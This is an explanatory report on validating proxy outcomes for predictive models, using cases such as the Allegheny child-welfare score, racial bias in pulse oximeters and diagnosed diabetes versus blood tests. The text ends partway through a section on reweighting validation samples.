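# Testing proxy data and proxy goals against outside evidence before a predictive model relies on them

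## Why predictive models are trained on stand-ins

A predictive model is a statistical rule that analysts fit to past cases and then apply to new ones. Fitting it requires a recorded outcome, but the outcome people care about is often not recorded. So analysts use a proxy, a recorded quantity that they hope moves with that outcome, such as health spending for illness, arrests for crime, or a manager's rating for the quality of someone's work. A model can predict its proxy very well and still mislead the people who act on its predictions.

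Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have used a model that turns a family's records into a risk score from 1 to 20. They want to know whether the child is in danger. The county's Department of Human Services, on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". But Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) trained the model's second version on a narrower outcome, whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years, as they explain in their report *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A removal depends on what happened to the child, but also on who reported it, whether staff investigated, and how a caseworker and a judge interpreted the evidence.

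The developers acknowledged that true maltreatment rates are very difficult and perhaps impossible to determine, and they accepted as valid the worry that such a model predicts how institutions respond rather than the underlying danger. They had already dropped one proxy from the first version, which also predicted whether someone would report the same child again. High scores on that measure could come from a custody dispute that led to repeated calls about the same issue. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so predicting it over-represented Black children.

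### Why the target is missing

T denotes the target, which is what the decision-maker wants to know or improve, whether or not anyone can record it. S denotes the proxy, the recorded quantity used in its place. In Allegheny, T is serious maltreatment and S is court-ordered removal. A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, so here S is also the label.

Often T is an abstraction that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and risk of reoffending as examples. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use predictive models, notes that finance datasets have no variable called "creditworthiness", though they do have income.

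A target can also be concrete but take too long to observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists delayed outcomes among the reasons accurate models fail to improve anything. It describes a six-year trial of data-driven student advising at Georgia State University that raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A university that wants a model next term will train it on an outcome it can observe sooner.

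A third obstacle is expense. A laboratory test can detect diabetes, but testing everyone takes money and patients' working time, so a dataset may contain only diagnoses and count people who never saw a doctor as healthy.

Finally, an organisation may record the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. For example, courts learn whether a defendant fails to appear only if they release that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem, which is usually called selective labels. It affects the Allegheny model because the developers had records of 82,211 referred children but trained and tested the model on the 45,801 whose cases staff had chosen to investigate.

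Let A stand for an action or treatment, such as an investigation or a place on a care programme. A determines which outcomes get recorded, and it can also change the stand-in S and the target T themselves, in different directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical programme that improves patients' health while raising their medical costs. If S is cost and T is need for care, the programme makes its patients look needier even though their need has fallen.

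### Three uses of a proxy

The Allegheny model uses a proxy as its label. Most of this report is about proxy labels, because an error in the label affects everything the model learns.

A model's inputs (X) can also be proxies. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, income stands in for socioeconomic status, but it can be a poor proxy, as it is for an artist with large savings and a small income. Income itself may also have to be measured by proxy. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding wages over a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch, in a report Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

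The remaining use concerns G, membership of a group such as a race or sex. An auditor who wants to compare a model's errors between racial groups but has no record of race may infer it from surname and address. The inferred groups are surrogate data for the missing G, and mistakes in them affect the audit even if the model never used them. S still refers only to proxies of T.

### Random, systematic and differential error

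A proxy's effect on a model depends on how the proxy differs from the quantity it stands in for. Jacobs and Wallach begin with the example of measuring a person's height repeatedly with a ruler. Each reading is the true height plus some error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height.

Random error in a label is fairly harmless if it averages zero whatever the person's target value, inputs and group. The label is then S = T + e, where T is the target and e is the error. Among people with the same inputs X, the average of S equals the average of T, so a model fitted to enough cases arrives at the right predictions, though it needs more data than it would without the error. Random error in an input does more damage because it weakens the link between that input and the outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen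 Sink* (2023) suggests that researchers neglected faulty labels partly because they assumed the faults were random.

Random errors do more damage when labels are yes-or-no. If clerks enter the wrong answer in a random 10% of cases, the recorded risks still rank people correctly, but the risk levels are wrong. A true risk of 5% becomes a recorded risk of 14%, and a true risk of 90% becomes 82%.

Systematic error shifts data in one direction, and in a label it is called label bias. If records miss a fifth of need equally for everyone, a model trained on them predicts four-fifths of each person's true risk. It still ranks people correctly, which is enough for deciding who goes first. It is not enough when scores are compared with a fixed cut-off, because people whose true risk is just above the cut-off are scored below it.

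Differential error leads a model to discriminate because the error differs between groups of people with the same target value. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. A man and a woman of equal height therefore tend to have different recorded heights, and a model trained on those profiles would reproduce the gap as though it were real. Using the model only to rank people no longer avoids the problem, since it would rank men above equally tall women.

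The error can vary with an input as well as between groups. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses diabetes to show that if mistakes in recorded diagnoses correlate with a predictor, the model's mistakes can correlate with it too. Adding an input can therefore make a model worse. If people who live far from a clinic are sicker than average but receive fewer diagnoses, adding distance to the inputs improves the prediction of recorded diagnoses but worsens the prediction of actual illness. An analyst who checks only the fit to recorded diagnoses will keep the variable.

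### Construct validity

All this assumes that someone knows how S relates to T, but usually nobody has T to compare with S. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and ability. Their standard check was to correlate a test with a criterion, an outside measure that everyone accepts as correct, but no such criterion exists for a trait such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that researchers must investigate construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture, whenever no criterion "is accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured".

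In one worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Calling it a measure of anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose the investigator then finds that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition now seems a less likely explanation. The case for anxiety rests on all of these results, including the near absence of correlation with class and vocational aims.

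Cronbach and Meehl were equally critical of the criterion used to judge a test. A psychiatrist may rate a patient "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, but that behavior is no better a sample of rigidity than the test being examined. The same warning applies to any outside measurement used to judge a proxy.

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to algorithms. They first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. A model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects, including whether scores look plausible, cover the whole concept, agree with other measures of it, avoid picking up something else (discriminant validity) and predict facts that the concept ought to predict. They treat validity as a matter of degree.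 Agreement between measures can be misleading, because a reoffending score trained on arrests will probably correlate with other scores trained on arrests even if arrests don't track crime. The framework has since spread beyond risk scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, draws on it to examine language models used as judges.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into a measurement step, which links S to T by assumption, and a prediction step, in which the model learns to predict S from X. Testing on held-out data, the routine check in machine learning, examines only the prediction step. Many developers never state the measurement step. In a table of published methods, Guerdan and colleagues list five that assume S and T are equivalent.

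### Two groups with equal need

In a hypothetical example, Groups 1 and 2 have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group need help. Records capture 80% of the people in need in Group 1 but only 50% in Group 2, perhaps because people in Group 2 find it harder to see a doctor. Nobody is recorded as needing help by mistake. The records therefore show 160 people in need in Group 1 (16%) and 100 in Group 2 (10%), although the true rate is 20% in both.

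The usual test of a risk score is calibration, which means that predicted and observed outcomes agree at each score. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10% should have the outcome. A model that predicts 16% for members of Group 1 and 10% for members of Group 2 is perfectly calibrated against the proxy in both groups. Against the target, it underestimates need in both, and does much worse in Group 2, where it predicts only half of the true need. Richer inputs do not help if the capture rates stay the same. A person in Group 1 with a true risk of 30% gets a score of 24%, while a person in Group 2 needs a true risk of 48% to get the same score.

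Checking calibration by group can lead to the wrong correction if the outcome data are wrong. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the check works. Among Asian patients to whom a diabetes model fitted without race gave a risk of 1.15%, the actual rate was close to 2%, above the 1.5% threshold for screening. Adding race to the inputs removed the discrepancy. In the two-group example, a model with no information on group predicts 13% for everyone. The recorded rate in Group 2 is 10%, but the true rate is 20%. An auditor who relies on the records will conclude that the model overstates need in Group 2 and will lower scores that are already too low.

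No cleverer use of the records would save the auditor, because several different situations produce exactly the same records:

| Situation | In need (Group 1 / Group 2) | Share captured (Group 1 / Group 2) | Recorded (Group 1 / Group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal need, unequal capture | 200 / 200 | 80% / 50% | 160 / 100 |
| Unequal need, equal capture | 200 / 125 | 80% / 80% | 160 / 100 |
| Unequal need, full capture | 160 / 100 | 100% / 100% | 160 / 100 |

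Any statistic computed from the records alone takes the same value in every row, whether it measures accuracy, calibration or error rates by group. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, give the general form. With no false entries, the recorded rate among people with inputs X in group G is the capture rate times the true rate:

P(S = 1 | X, G) = c(X, G) × P(T = 1 | X, G)

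The data determine the product of need and c, but not either factor separately. Since c cannot exceed 1, need in Group 2 must be at least 10%. Obermeyer and colleagues also warn, from practice, that no basic check will reveal that a model is predicting the wrong target.

Choosing between the two rows requires either an assumption about c or information from elsewhere. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) presents a method for estimating true outcomes from biased reports. The method requires both stated assumptions and additional measurements that the source of the bias does not influence. In the example, a careful survey of 400 people from Group 2 would find about 80 in need if the first row is true and about 50 if the second is.

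In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped to develop the Allegheny tool, found that it narrowed the gap between the investigation rates of Black and White children by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. This finding is about decisions, so it doesn't require measuring T. They also argue that both groups of children were better off, but they use later removals to identify false alarms and missed cases, so this argument depends on how good a proxy removal is.

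Hospital records come closer to an outside measurement. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for injury were higher after a high-risk referral than after other referrals, by a factor of 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children. Removal may be a weaker sign of harm for Black children, though different injury rates in the comparison groups could also produce the gap. The developers included cancer as a check, since a maltreatment score should not predict it. The association with cancer was indistinguishable from zero for all children together, but the odds ratio for non-Black children was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43). That result is hard to reconcile with the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies risk of abuse-related injury only. *Better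 Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection risk score, reports a similar comparison using state hospital records that the score's developers never had. Higher scores were associated with more hospital visits of the kinds that can indicate maltreatment, and the pattern held across racial, gender and socioeconomic groups.

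## Stating the target and finding an independent measurement of it

An organisation can check a proxy against an outside measurement only after deciding what both are supposed to measure, and organisations often haven't decided. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a typical case in which an analyst asks the head of a health team what its "risk engine" predicts, and the team leader answers that it predicts risk. The analyst has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the model predicts how much each patient's care will cost over the next year.

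Validation therefore starts with a written claim about what the proxy stands for. The search for an outside measurement follows from it.

### The written claim

A usable claim names the decision, the target T, the variable S that the model actually predicts, the population, the groups for whom S is most likely to go wrong, and the largest error that the organisation will accept. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend starting with a table that sets the "ideal target" (T) beside the "actual target" (S). Two rows of theirs concern emergency triage and missed appointments, and they rate the risk of bias as high in both:

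| Algorithm | Ideal target (T) | Actual target (S) | Why S may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index, for deciding who is seen first | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | At equal urgency, resource use varies with race and insurance |
| "No-show" prediction, for clinic scheduling | Missing an appointment by choice | Missing any earlier appointment, for any reason | Some groups face more obstacles to getting to a clinic |

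The decision determines what T should be and which errors matter. In triage, the serious mistake is to leave someone with a critical condition waiting. Assessing a patient who turns out not to be urgent is a smaller mistake, because the medical team can then set that patient aside. To make T measurable, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that standard, the existing index identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

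With missed appointments, the same label can be wrong for one decision and right for another. Suppose a clinic double-books the slots of patients who seem likely to stay away. A patient who missed a visit because the bus never came will then get a crowded appointment next time, so the clinic needs to know who stays away by choice. If the clinic wants to offer people a lift instead, patients with transport trouble are the ones it is looking for, and "any missed appointment" may be a reasonable label. A claim for the double-booking clinic might read:

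> The clinic will double-book the appointments of adult patients whose no-show scores are in the top tenth. The score predicts missed appointments of any kind (S), and the clinic uses it as a proxy for appointments that patients choose to miss (T). It may overstate T for patients without a car and for patients who can't leave work. The clinic will stop using the score if the share of flagged patients who chose to miss their appointments is more than five percentage points lower in either group than among other flagged patients.

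The groups, the outside measurement and the tolerance have to be written down before anyone sees results. An analyst who can choose them afterwards will usually find some combination that the proxy passes. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before hospitals use them, shows the value of a fixed limit. It allows a gap of at most 0.05 between groups in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above one without it. In a test on data from a 2024 US health survey, the gap was 0.328. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.221, still over the limit. With no limit set beforehand, someone could have presented the smaller figure as an improvement.

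Device regulators write claims in even more detail. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Here T is the oxygen saturation of arterial blood and S is the reading on the clip. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that manufacturers test each device on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. It also recommends collecting at least 3,000 readings, each paired with a blood sample, spread over saturations from 70% to 100%. None of the volunteers should have taken part in calibrating the device.

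The tolerance in the draft is a root-mean-square error below 3 percentage points. A device could meet that limit and still perform differently between groups. If it reads 2 points too high on average in one group, with random scatter of 2 points around that average, its error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, and it passes. The FDA asks separately for evidence that performance does not differ with skin pigmentation. The population is a weaker part of the claim because the volunteers are healthy, while many people who wear oximeters are very ill. An expert panel told the agency in 2022 that weak blood flow is one of the factors that explain some of the differences in performance between patients.

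A thought experiment can improve a claim before anyone collects data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", which researchers devised while examining child-welfare models. The test is to imagine a model that predicts S with perfect accuracy and ask what would still be worrying about using it. Better modelling cannot remove those remaining worries. For example, even if a model predicted missed appointments perfectly, the patient with the unreliable bus would still get the double-booked slot.

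### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. Going through them helps an analyst decide which groups and errors the claim should cover.

Outcome measurement error is also called label bias. An employer who trains a model on managers' reviews to predict job performance also trains it on whatever else influences those reviews. This problem can arise even when nobody's decision affects the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of food. The other four problems arise only when an action affects what happens to people or what gets recorded about them.

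Intervention effects occur when past actions changed the outcome. Suppose a college tutors the students who seem likely to fail, and many of them pass. A model trained on the results rates similar students as low risk, and a college that relied on it would withdraw the tutoring. The college needs to predict how students would do without help. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that models that ignore intervention effects underestimate risk for high-risk people who would benefit most from the intervention.

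Lenders face the same selective labels problem as courts: courts learn only about the defendants they release, and lenders learn only about the applicants they approve. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the lender approves 600, and 60 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 10%, but the rate for all applicants could be anything from 6%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 46%, if none would. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range, but differences between loan officers might. If applicants are assigned to officers roughly at random, and some officers approve nearly everyone, those officers' files show what happens when people whom stricter officers would reject get loans. Guerdan and colleagues list a published method that relies on such differences.

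When past decision-makers refused some kinds of people more often than others, the recorded outcomes under-represent those people. Because of this selection bias, a model has less data on the cases where its advice would change the decision. For example, models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups whom courts historically denied bail.

Confounding is the hardest of these problems to repair. A social worker who takes a call about a child may hear something that the database doesn't record. If that information prompts an investigation and is also a sign of danger, then investigated and uninvestigated children with identical inputs X face different risks. Adjusting for X will not make the two groups comparable, because X doesn't include what the social worker heard.

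The Allegheny label has all five problems. Removal is not the same as harm, and the label relies on investigated families. Services may also prevent a removal, and staff choose whom to investigate partly based on conversations that are not in the model's data.

### Where an outside measurement can come from

An external measurement does not have to be perfect. It needs errors that do not depend on the errors in S. Most candidates belong to one of five types, which differ in cost and in how they usually fail:

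| Source | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a subsample | Skilled hours for every case, so samples are small | Reviewers disagree, and they see only what is in the file |
| Linked records from another institution | Legal agreements and matching of names; little per case after that | Wrong or missed matches; people who never went there seem to have had no problem |
| Population survey | Very expensive to run, though often free to reuse | Refusals and faulty memory; rarely possible to match to an organisation's own cases |
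| Physical test | Equipment, staff time and discomfort | Often available only for people whom someone chose to test; may cover a small part of T |
| Later outcome | Waiting, sometimes for years | Treatment in the meantime changes it; people move away or drop out |

Many good validations combine types of measurement. A survey can include a physical test, and giving it to everyone avoids the selection that occurs when doctors choose whom to test. An organisation with a small budget can have experts review a few hundred cases, learn from the review how cheaper linked records fail, and then use those records for the remaining cases. A subsample can also deliberately overrepresent small groups, as long as the analysis weights each case correctly.

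Several imperfect measurements are often better than one. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that even a blood pressure reading exists only for patients who came in, so they checked a spending-based score against diagnoses and several laboratory results. Guerdan and colleagues describe a related procedure, "outcome cross-validation", in which analysts train a model on one proxy and test its predictions against others that experts consider reasonable. A child-protection agency could train a model on removals and test it against substantiated allegations, repeat referrals and hospital admissions. Accurate predictions of all of them would be encouraging, but how much so depends on where those records came from.

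In medicine, "external validation" usually means testing a model on patients from somewhere else, which does not necessarily provide a new way of measuring T. If both hospitals record an outcome with the same fault, a model that has learned the fault will pass in both places. External validation can still expose serious failures. Liu and colleagues describe an outside test in which a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic missed 67% of patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

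### When two measures share a mistake

The two-group example from the previous section shows how agreement between two data sources can mislead. In Group 2, the records capture only 100 of the 200 people in need, say because the others never saw a doctor. Suppose an analyst checks these records against insurance claims. Claims also require a doctor's visit, so they identify the same 100 people. The two sources agree about everyone in the group, but both miss the other 100 people in need.

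Now suppose the analyst uses a survey that detects 80% of the people in need, whether or not they have seen a doctor, and raises no false alarms. It finds 160 people, of whom 80 are in the records and 80 are not. Agreement is much worse than it was with the claims, but the survey is far more useful. It found 80 of the 100 people already known to be in need, which suggests that it detects about 80% of them. If it does equally well among people missing from the records, the total is 160 ÷ 0.8, or 200, which is correct. The general formula is

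estimated number in need = (number in S × number in M) ÷ number in both

where M is the second measurement. Applied to the claims, the formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 100, or 100, which is only half the true number.

The formula works for the survey because its errors are independent of the records' errors. Among people with the same value of T, knowing S does not help predict M (M ⊥ S | T). Guerdan and colleagues note that latent class analysis, a long-established method for combining several proxies into an estimate of T, relies on the same assumption.

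An analyst cannot tell from the two lists alone whether the assumption holds, and has to find out who noticed the problem behind each entry, who decided to act, who recorded it and who paid. If both sources share any of these steps, both can miss the same people there. Partial overlap is normal and worth stating. For example, *RISED* checks predictions of diagnosed diabetes against HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels. It describes the test as "less circular" than the diagnosis, but notes that HbA1c shares causes with the model's inputs.

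### Pulse oximeters against arterial blood

Oximeter readings can be checked against an unusually good independent measurement. A laboratory instrument can measure oxygen saturation directly in blood from an artery, without shining light through skin. Drawing this blood requires puncturing the artery, so hospitals use the oximeter for routine monitoring.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared pulse oximeter readings with oxygen saturation measured in blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at their own hospital, and 37,308 pairs from intensive care units at 178 other hospitals. They counted how often an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, which seems acceptable, was paired with a blood saturation below 88%, a condition called occult, or hidden, hypoxaemia. At Michigan, this occurred in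 88 of 749 samples from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). At the other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation hardly changed them.

This is differential error in a device that doctors use to decide who gets oxygen. Any hospital model that uses the reading as an input inherits this error. Obermeyer and colleagues think it probably arose because developers calibrated the devices mainly on White patients.

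The Michigan data also have a selective-labels problem, because a pair of readings exists only if a doctor ordered an arterial sample. If doctors do that when a patient looks worse than the oximeter reading suggests, hidden hypoxaemia will be more common in the data than among patients in general. The gap between Black and White patients would be misleading only if doctors also decided differently by race when to order a sample. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because every volunteer gives blood on a fixed schedule. The FDA cites such studies from 2005 and 2022 as suggesting that some devices are less accurate on darker skin, especially at low saturations. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than a larger hospital sample would have been.

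Later hospital studies extended the finding to other patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more hidden hypoxaemia in Black than White patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* used 9,023 paired readings and found rates of hidden hypoxaemia of 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

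A small average error can hide large individual errors. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a large set of measurements taken during surgery, in which oximeters read 0.6 points too high on average for Black patients and 0.2 points too low for White patients. These averages differ by only 0.8 points, but the standard deviation of the errors was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients. Large errors were therefore more common for Black patients, and such errors can cause a nurse to miss a patient who needs oxygen.

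Most of these studies also use a proxy for G, recording race when the suspected cause is skin pigment. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* used observed skin colour instead and found no clinically significant difference. It is weak evidence against the other results because it covers one institution and one advanced device, and 90% of the measurements came from patients at the lighter end of the scale. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* has a stronger design. Researchers measured skin tone with a handheld instrument in 903 patients at 24 English intensive care units and collected 11,018 pairs from five devices that the National Health Service had sent to people's homes during the pandemic. All the devices read too high when blood oxygen was low, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

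Whether these errors lead to worse outcomes is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, finds that hidden hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on clinical harm is too limited and inconsistent for firm conclusions.

Regulators have moved slowly. The FDA warned doctors and patients about oximeters' limitations in February 2021, convened expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance in January 2025. It expects some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without significant redesign. But Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The recommendations are still a draft six years after the Michigan study, and even the final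 version will not be binding.

### Diagnosed diabetes against blood tests

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey to test doctors' diagnoses as a label for diabetes. This US government survey asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and gives them a blood test. Because everyone is tested, the blood result does not depend on whether a doctor suspected diabetes. The study used data from about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70, collected from 2011 to 2018.

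They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis (S) from age, body mass index and race. They then compared its predictions with a fuller measure of T, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a positive blood test or a diagnosis. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race as an input had corrected the miscalibration when the model was trained on the right label, but it did not do so here because the model had learned how often doctors diagnose each group.

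The fuller measure includes everyone with a diagnosis and adds people whom only the blood test identified, so it can never show fewer cases than S. A model that predicts S correctly must therefore underestimate T on average, unless the blood test finds nobody new. The shortfall also differed by race, which is more informative because the definition does not guarantee it. It still makes sense to include diagnoses, because treatment can bring blood sugar down to normal and the blood test alone would count some well-treated patients as healthy.

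The racial difference is better established than its cause. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point to unequal access to care, and cite evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health characteristics. The survey shows that doctors missed more cases in some groups, but not at which step they missed them. The difference in missed cases is still enough to reject the assumption that S is equally complete for everyone.

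### Cancer recurrence against patients' charts

Unequal access can also bias a proxy in the opposite direction. Hospitals often want to predict whether a cancer will come back, but databases seldom have a field for recurrence. Analysts infer it from the services a patient uses, such as a new round of treatment. In *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models*, Khor, Basu and colleagues (2022) checked previously validated rules of this kind against detailed chart review for 175 patients who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer in one large health system.

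Overall, the rules did well. When they indicated a recurrence, the chart confirmed it 85% of the time, and when they indicated none, the chart agreed 95% of the time. But the confirmation rate was 90% for White patients, 82% for Black patients and 73% for Hispanic patients. These false alarms distorted the estimated risk of recurrence within five years:

| Group | Estimate from service use (S) | Estimate from chart review (T) |
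|---|---|---|
| White | 37% | 37% |
| Black | 55% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 57% | 41% |

A model trained on service use would learn that Hispanic patients face a risk 20 points higher than White patients, when the charts suggest 4 points. It would overstate their need, whereas the diabetes label understated it. The charts also suggest that the rules produced false alarms because some Black and Hispanic patients had received their first course of treatment late, and the rules misclassified it as treatment for a cancer that had returned. Statistics alone would have revealed the false alarms but not their cause. Changing the rules to account for when the first course began could reduce these errors.

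Only about 19 of the patients were Black, and the rules flagged perhaps ten or eleven of them, so changing the verdict on one chart would shift the 82% figure by around nine points. The chart review also isn't fully independent. A patient who never returned for follow-up has no new services and no new notes, so both methods will record no recurrence. The 95% agreement on patients without recurrence could be too high as a result, especially in any group that finds it harder to return. Linking the patients to a death register would be one way to check.

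### The Allegheny score against hospital injuries

After their first comparison with hospital records, the Allegheny tool's developers published another. Hospitals are a promising source because the people who record a child's injury there are not the people who decide on a removal. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, matched 47,305 children referred to the county between 2010 and 2016 with the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared children in the highest 5% of scores with children in the lower half:

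| Type of hospital visit | Highest-scoring 5% (per 100 children) | Lower-scoring half (per 100 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury recorded as abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers repeated the cancer check and found no association. Their earlier report had found none overall, but one among non-Black children.

These figures are good evidence that the score predicts something besides the behaviour of caseworkers and judges, but much weaker evidence of how accurate it is for any one child. In the highest-scoring group, 98 of every 100 children had no hospital visit for a recorded abuse injury. Some of them were surely harmed in ways that leave no injury, since the referrals include neglect. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70% of the maltreated children had no documented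 injury before doctors diagnosed the maltreatment. Injury records therefore cover only part of T.

The main objection is that hospital records have biases of their own. Staff have to suspect abuse before they record it, and how often they do so depends on local routine. *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse* describes an emergency department that reported 3% of burn cases to social services. After staff received a list of 13 warning signs, the figure rose to 12.1%. In a European survey, *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe*, only 28.6% of respondents used a screening tool. Nearly half of the hospitals with one used it only when staff already suspected maltreatment.

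Combining records from different institutions can change the count substantially. In *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, an expert panel judged cases from emergency departments and identified 102 maltreated children among 24,963. Adding reports to child-protection centres about children who had passed the hospital screening raised the number to 209. Anyone who had treated the panel's verdict as the truth would have missed about half of the known cases.

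Hospitals and child-protection agencies also influence each other. A doctor who suspects abuse may report it, and the report may lead to a removal, so one person's suspicion can produce both S and the measurement meant to check it. If doctors suspect some families more readily than others, both records will agree because both overstate harm in those families. Visits for any injury are less exposed to this bias, because staff record a broken arm whatever they think caused it. High-scoring children had about three times as many of these visits as low-scoring children, and ten times as many visits for recorded abuse. The larger ratio for abuse may be partly real, since abuse is closer to what the score is for, but it may also partly come from shared suspicion, so the threefold figure is the more cautious one to quote.

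Counts of all injuries still leave out children whose families went to another hospital or to none, which matters most for comparisons between racial groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues found the score more sensitive to the risks facing White children and concluded that the county might be giving those children too little protection. Another possibility, as in the earlier hospital comparison, is that removal is a poorer sign of harm for Black children. A third is that Black and White families differ in how often they take an injured child to that hospital. The linked records fit all three explanations, which call for different corrections to the score.

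## Measuring agreement and correcting for error

Once an organisation has an outside measurement for some of its cases, it can work out how far the proxy S departs from the target T. The measurement usually covers a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while the organisation wants to know about all of them. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe the procedure and software that teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook, use to get from one to the other. The software offers 46 checks, grouped into four levels:

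| Level | Question | Main checks | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the validated cases resemble the population? | Standardised mean difference, effective sample size | Reweight the cases, or collect new ones if the weights are too uneven |
| Unit | Does S track T case by case? | Bias, calibration error, sensitivity | Subtract the bias or recalibrate the scores; replace S if it ranks cases badly |
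| Estimate | Does S give the right total or average? | Error in the total, coverage | Correct the total with the validated cases |
| Domain | Does the relation between S and T hold in other settings? | Variation between past settings | Adjust for the usual gap and widen the interval |

The order matters. If the validated cases are unlike the population, every later check describes the wrong cases.

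### Whether the validated cases represent the population

Experts usually review cases that someone has flagged rather than a random sample, so their sample contains too many suspicious cases.

The standardised mean difference measures how much the validated sample differs from the population on a given input. It is the gap between their averages divided by the input's standard deviation. If validated patients average 52 years of age, the population averages 50 and the standard deviation is 15 years, the standardised difference is 2 ÷ 15, or 0.13. By convention, analysts ignore differences below 0.1.

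Reweighting can correct a larger gap. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 accounts, users have flagged 5,000. Experts review 800 flagged accounts and find 280 scams (35%), then review 200 unflagged accounts and find 2 (1%). The raw scam rate in the sample is 282 in 1,000, or 28.2%. But flagged accounts make up 80% of the sample and only 5% of the platform, so each reviewed account gets a weight equal to its group's share of the platform divided by that group's share of the sample. The weight is 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625 for a flagged account and 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 for an unflagged one. The weighted scam rate is 2.7%.

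The cost of uneven weights shows up in the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

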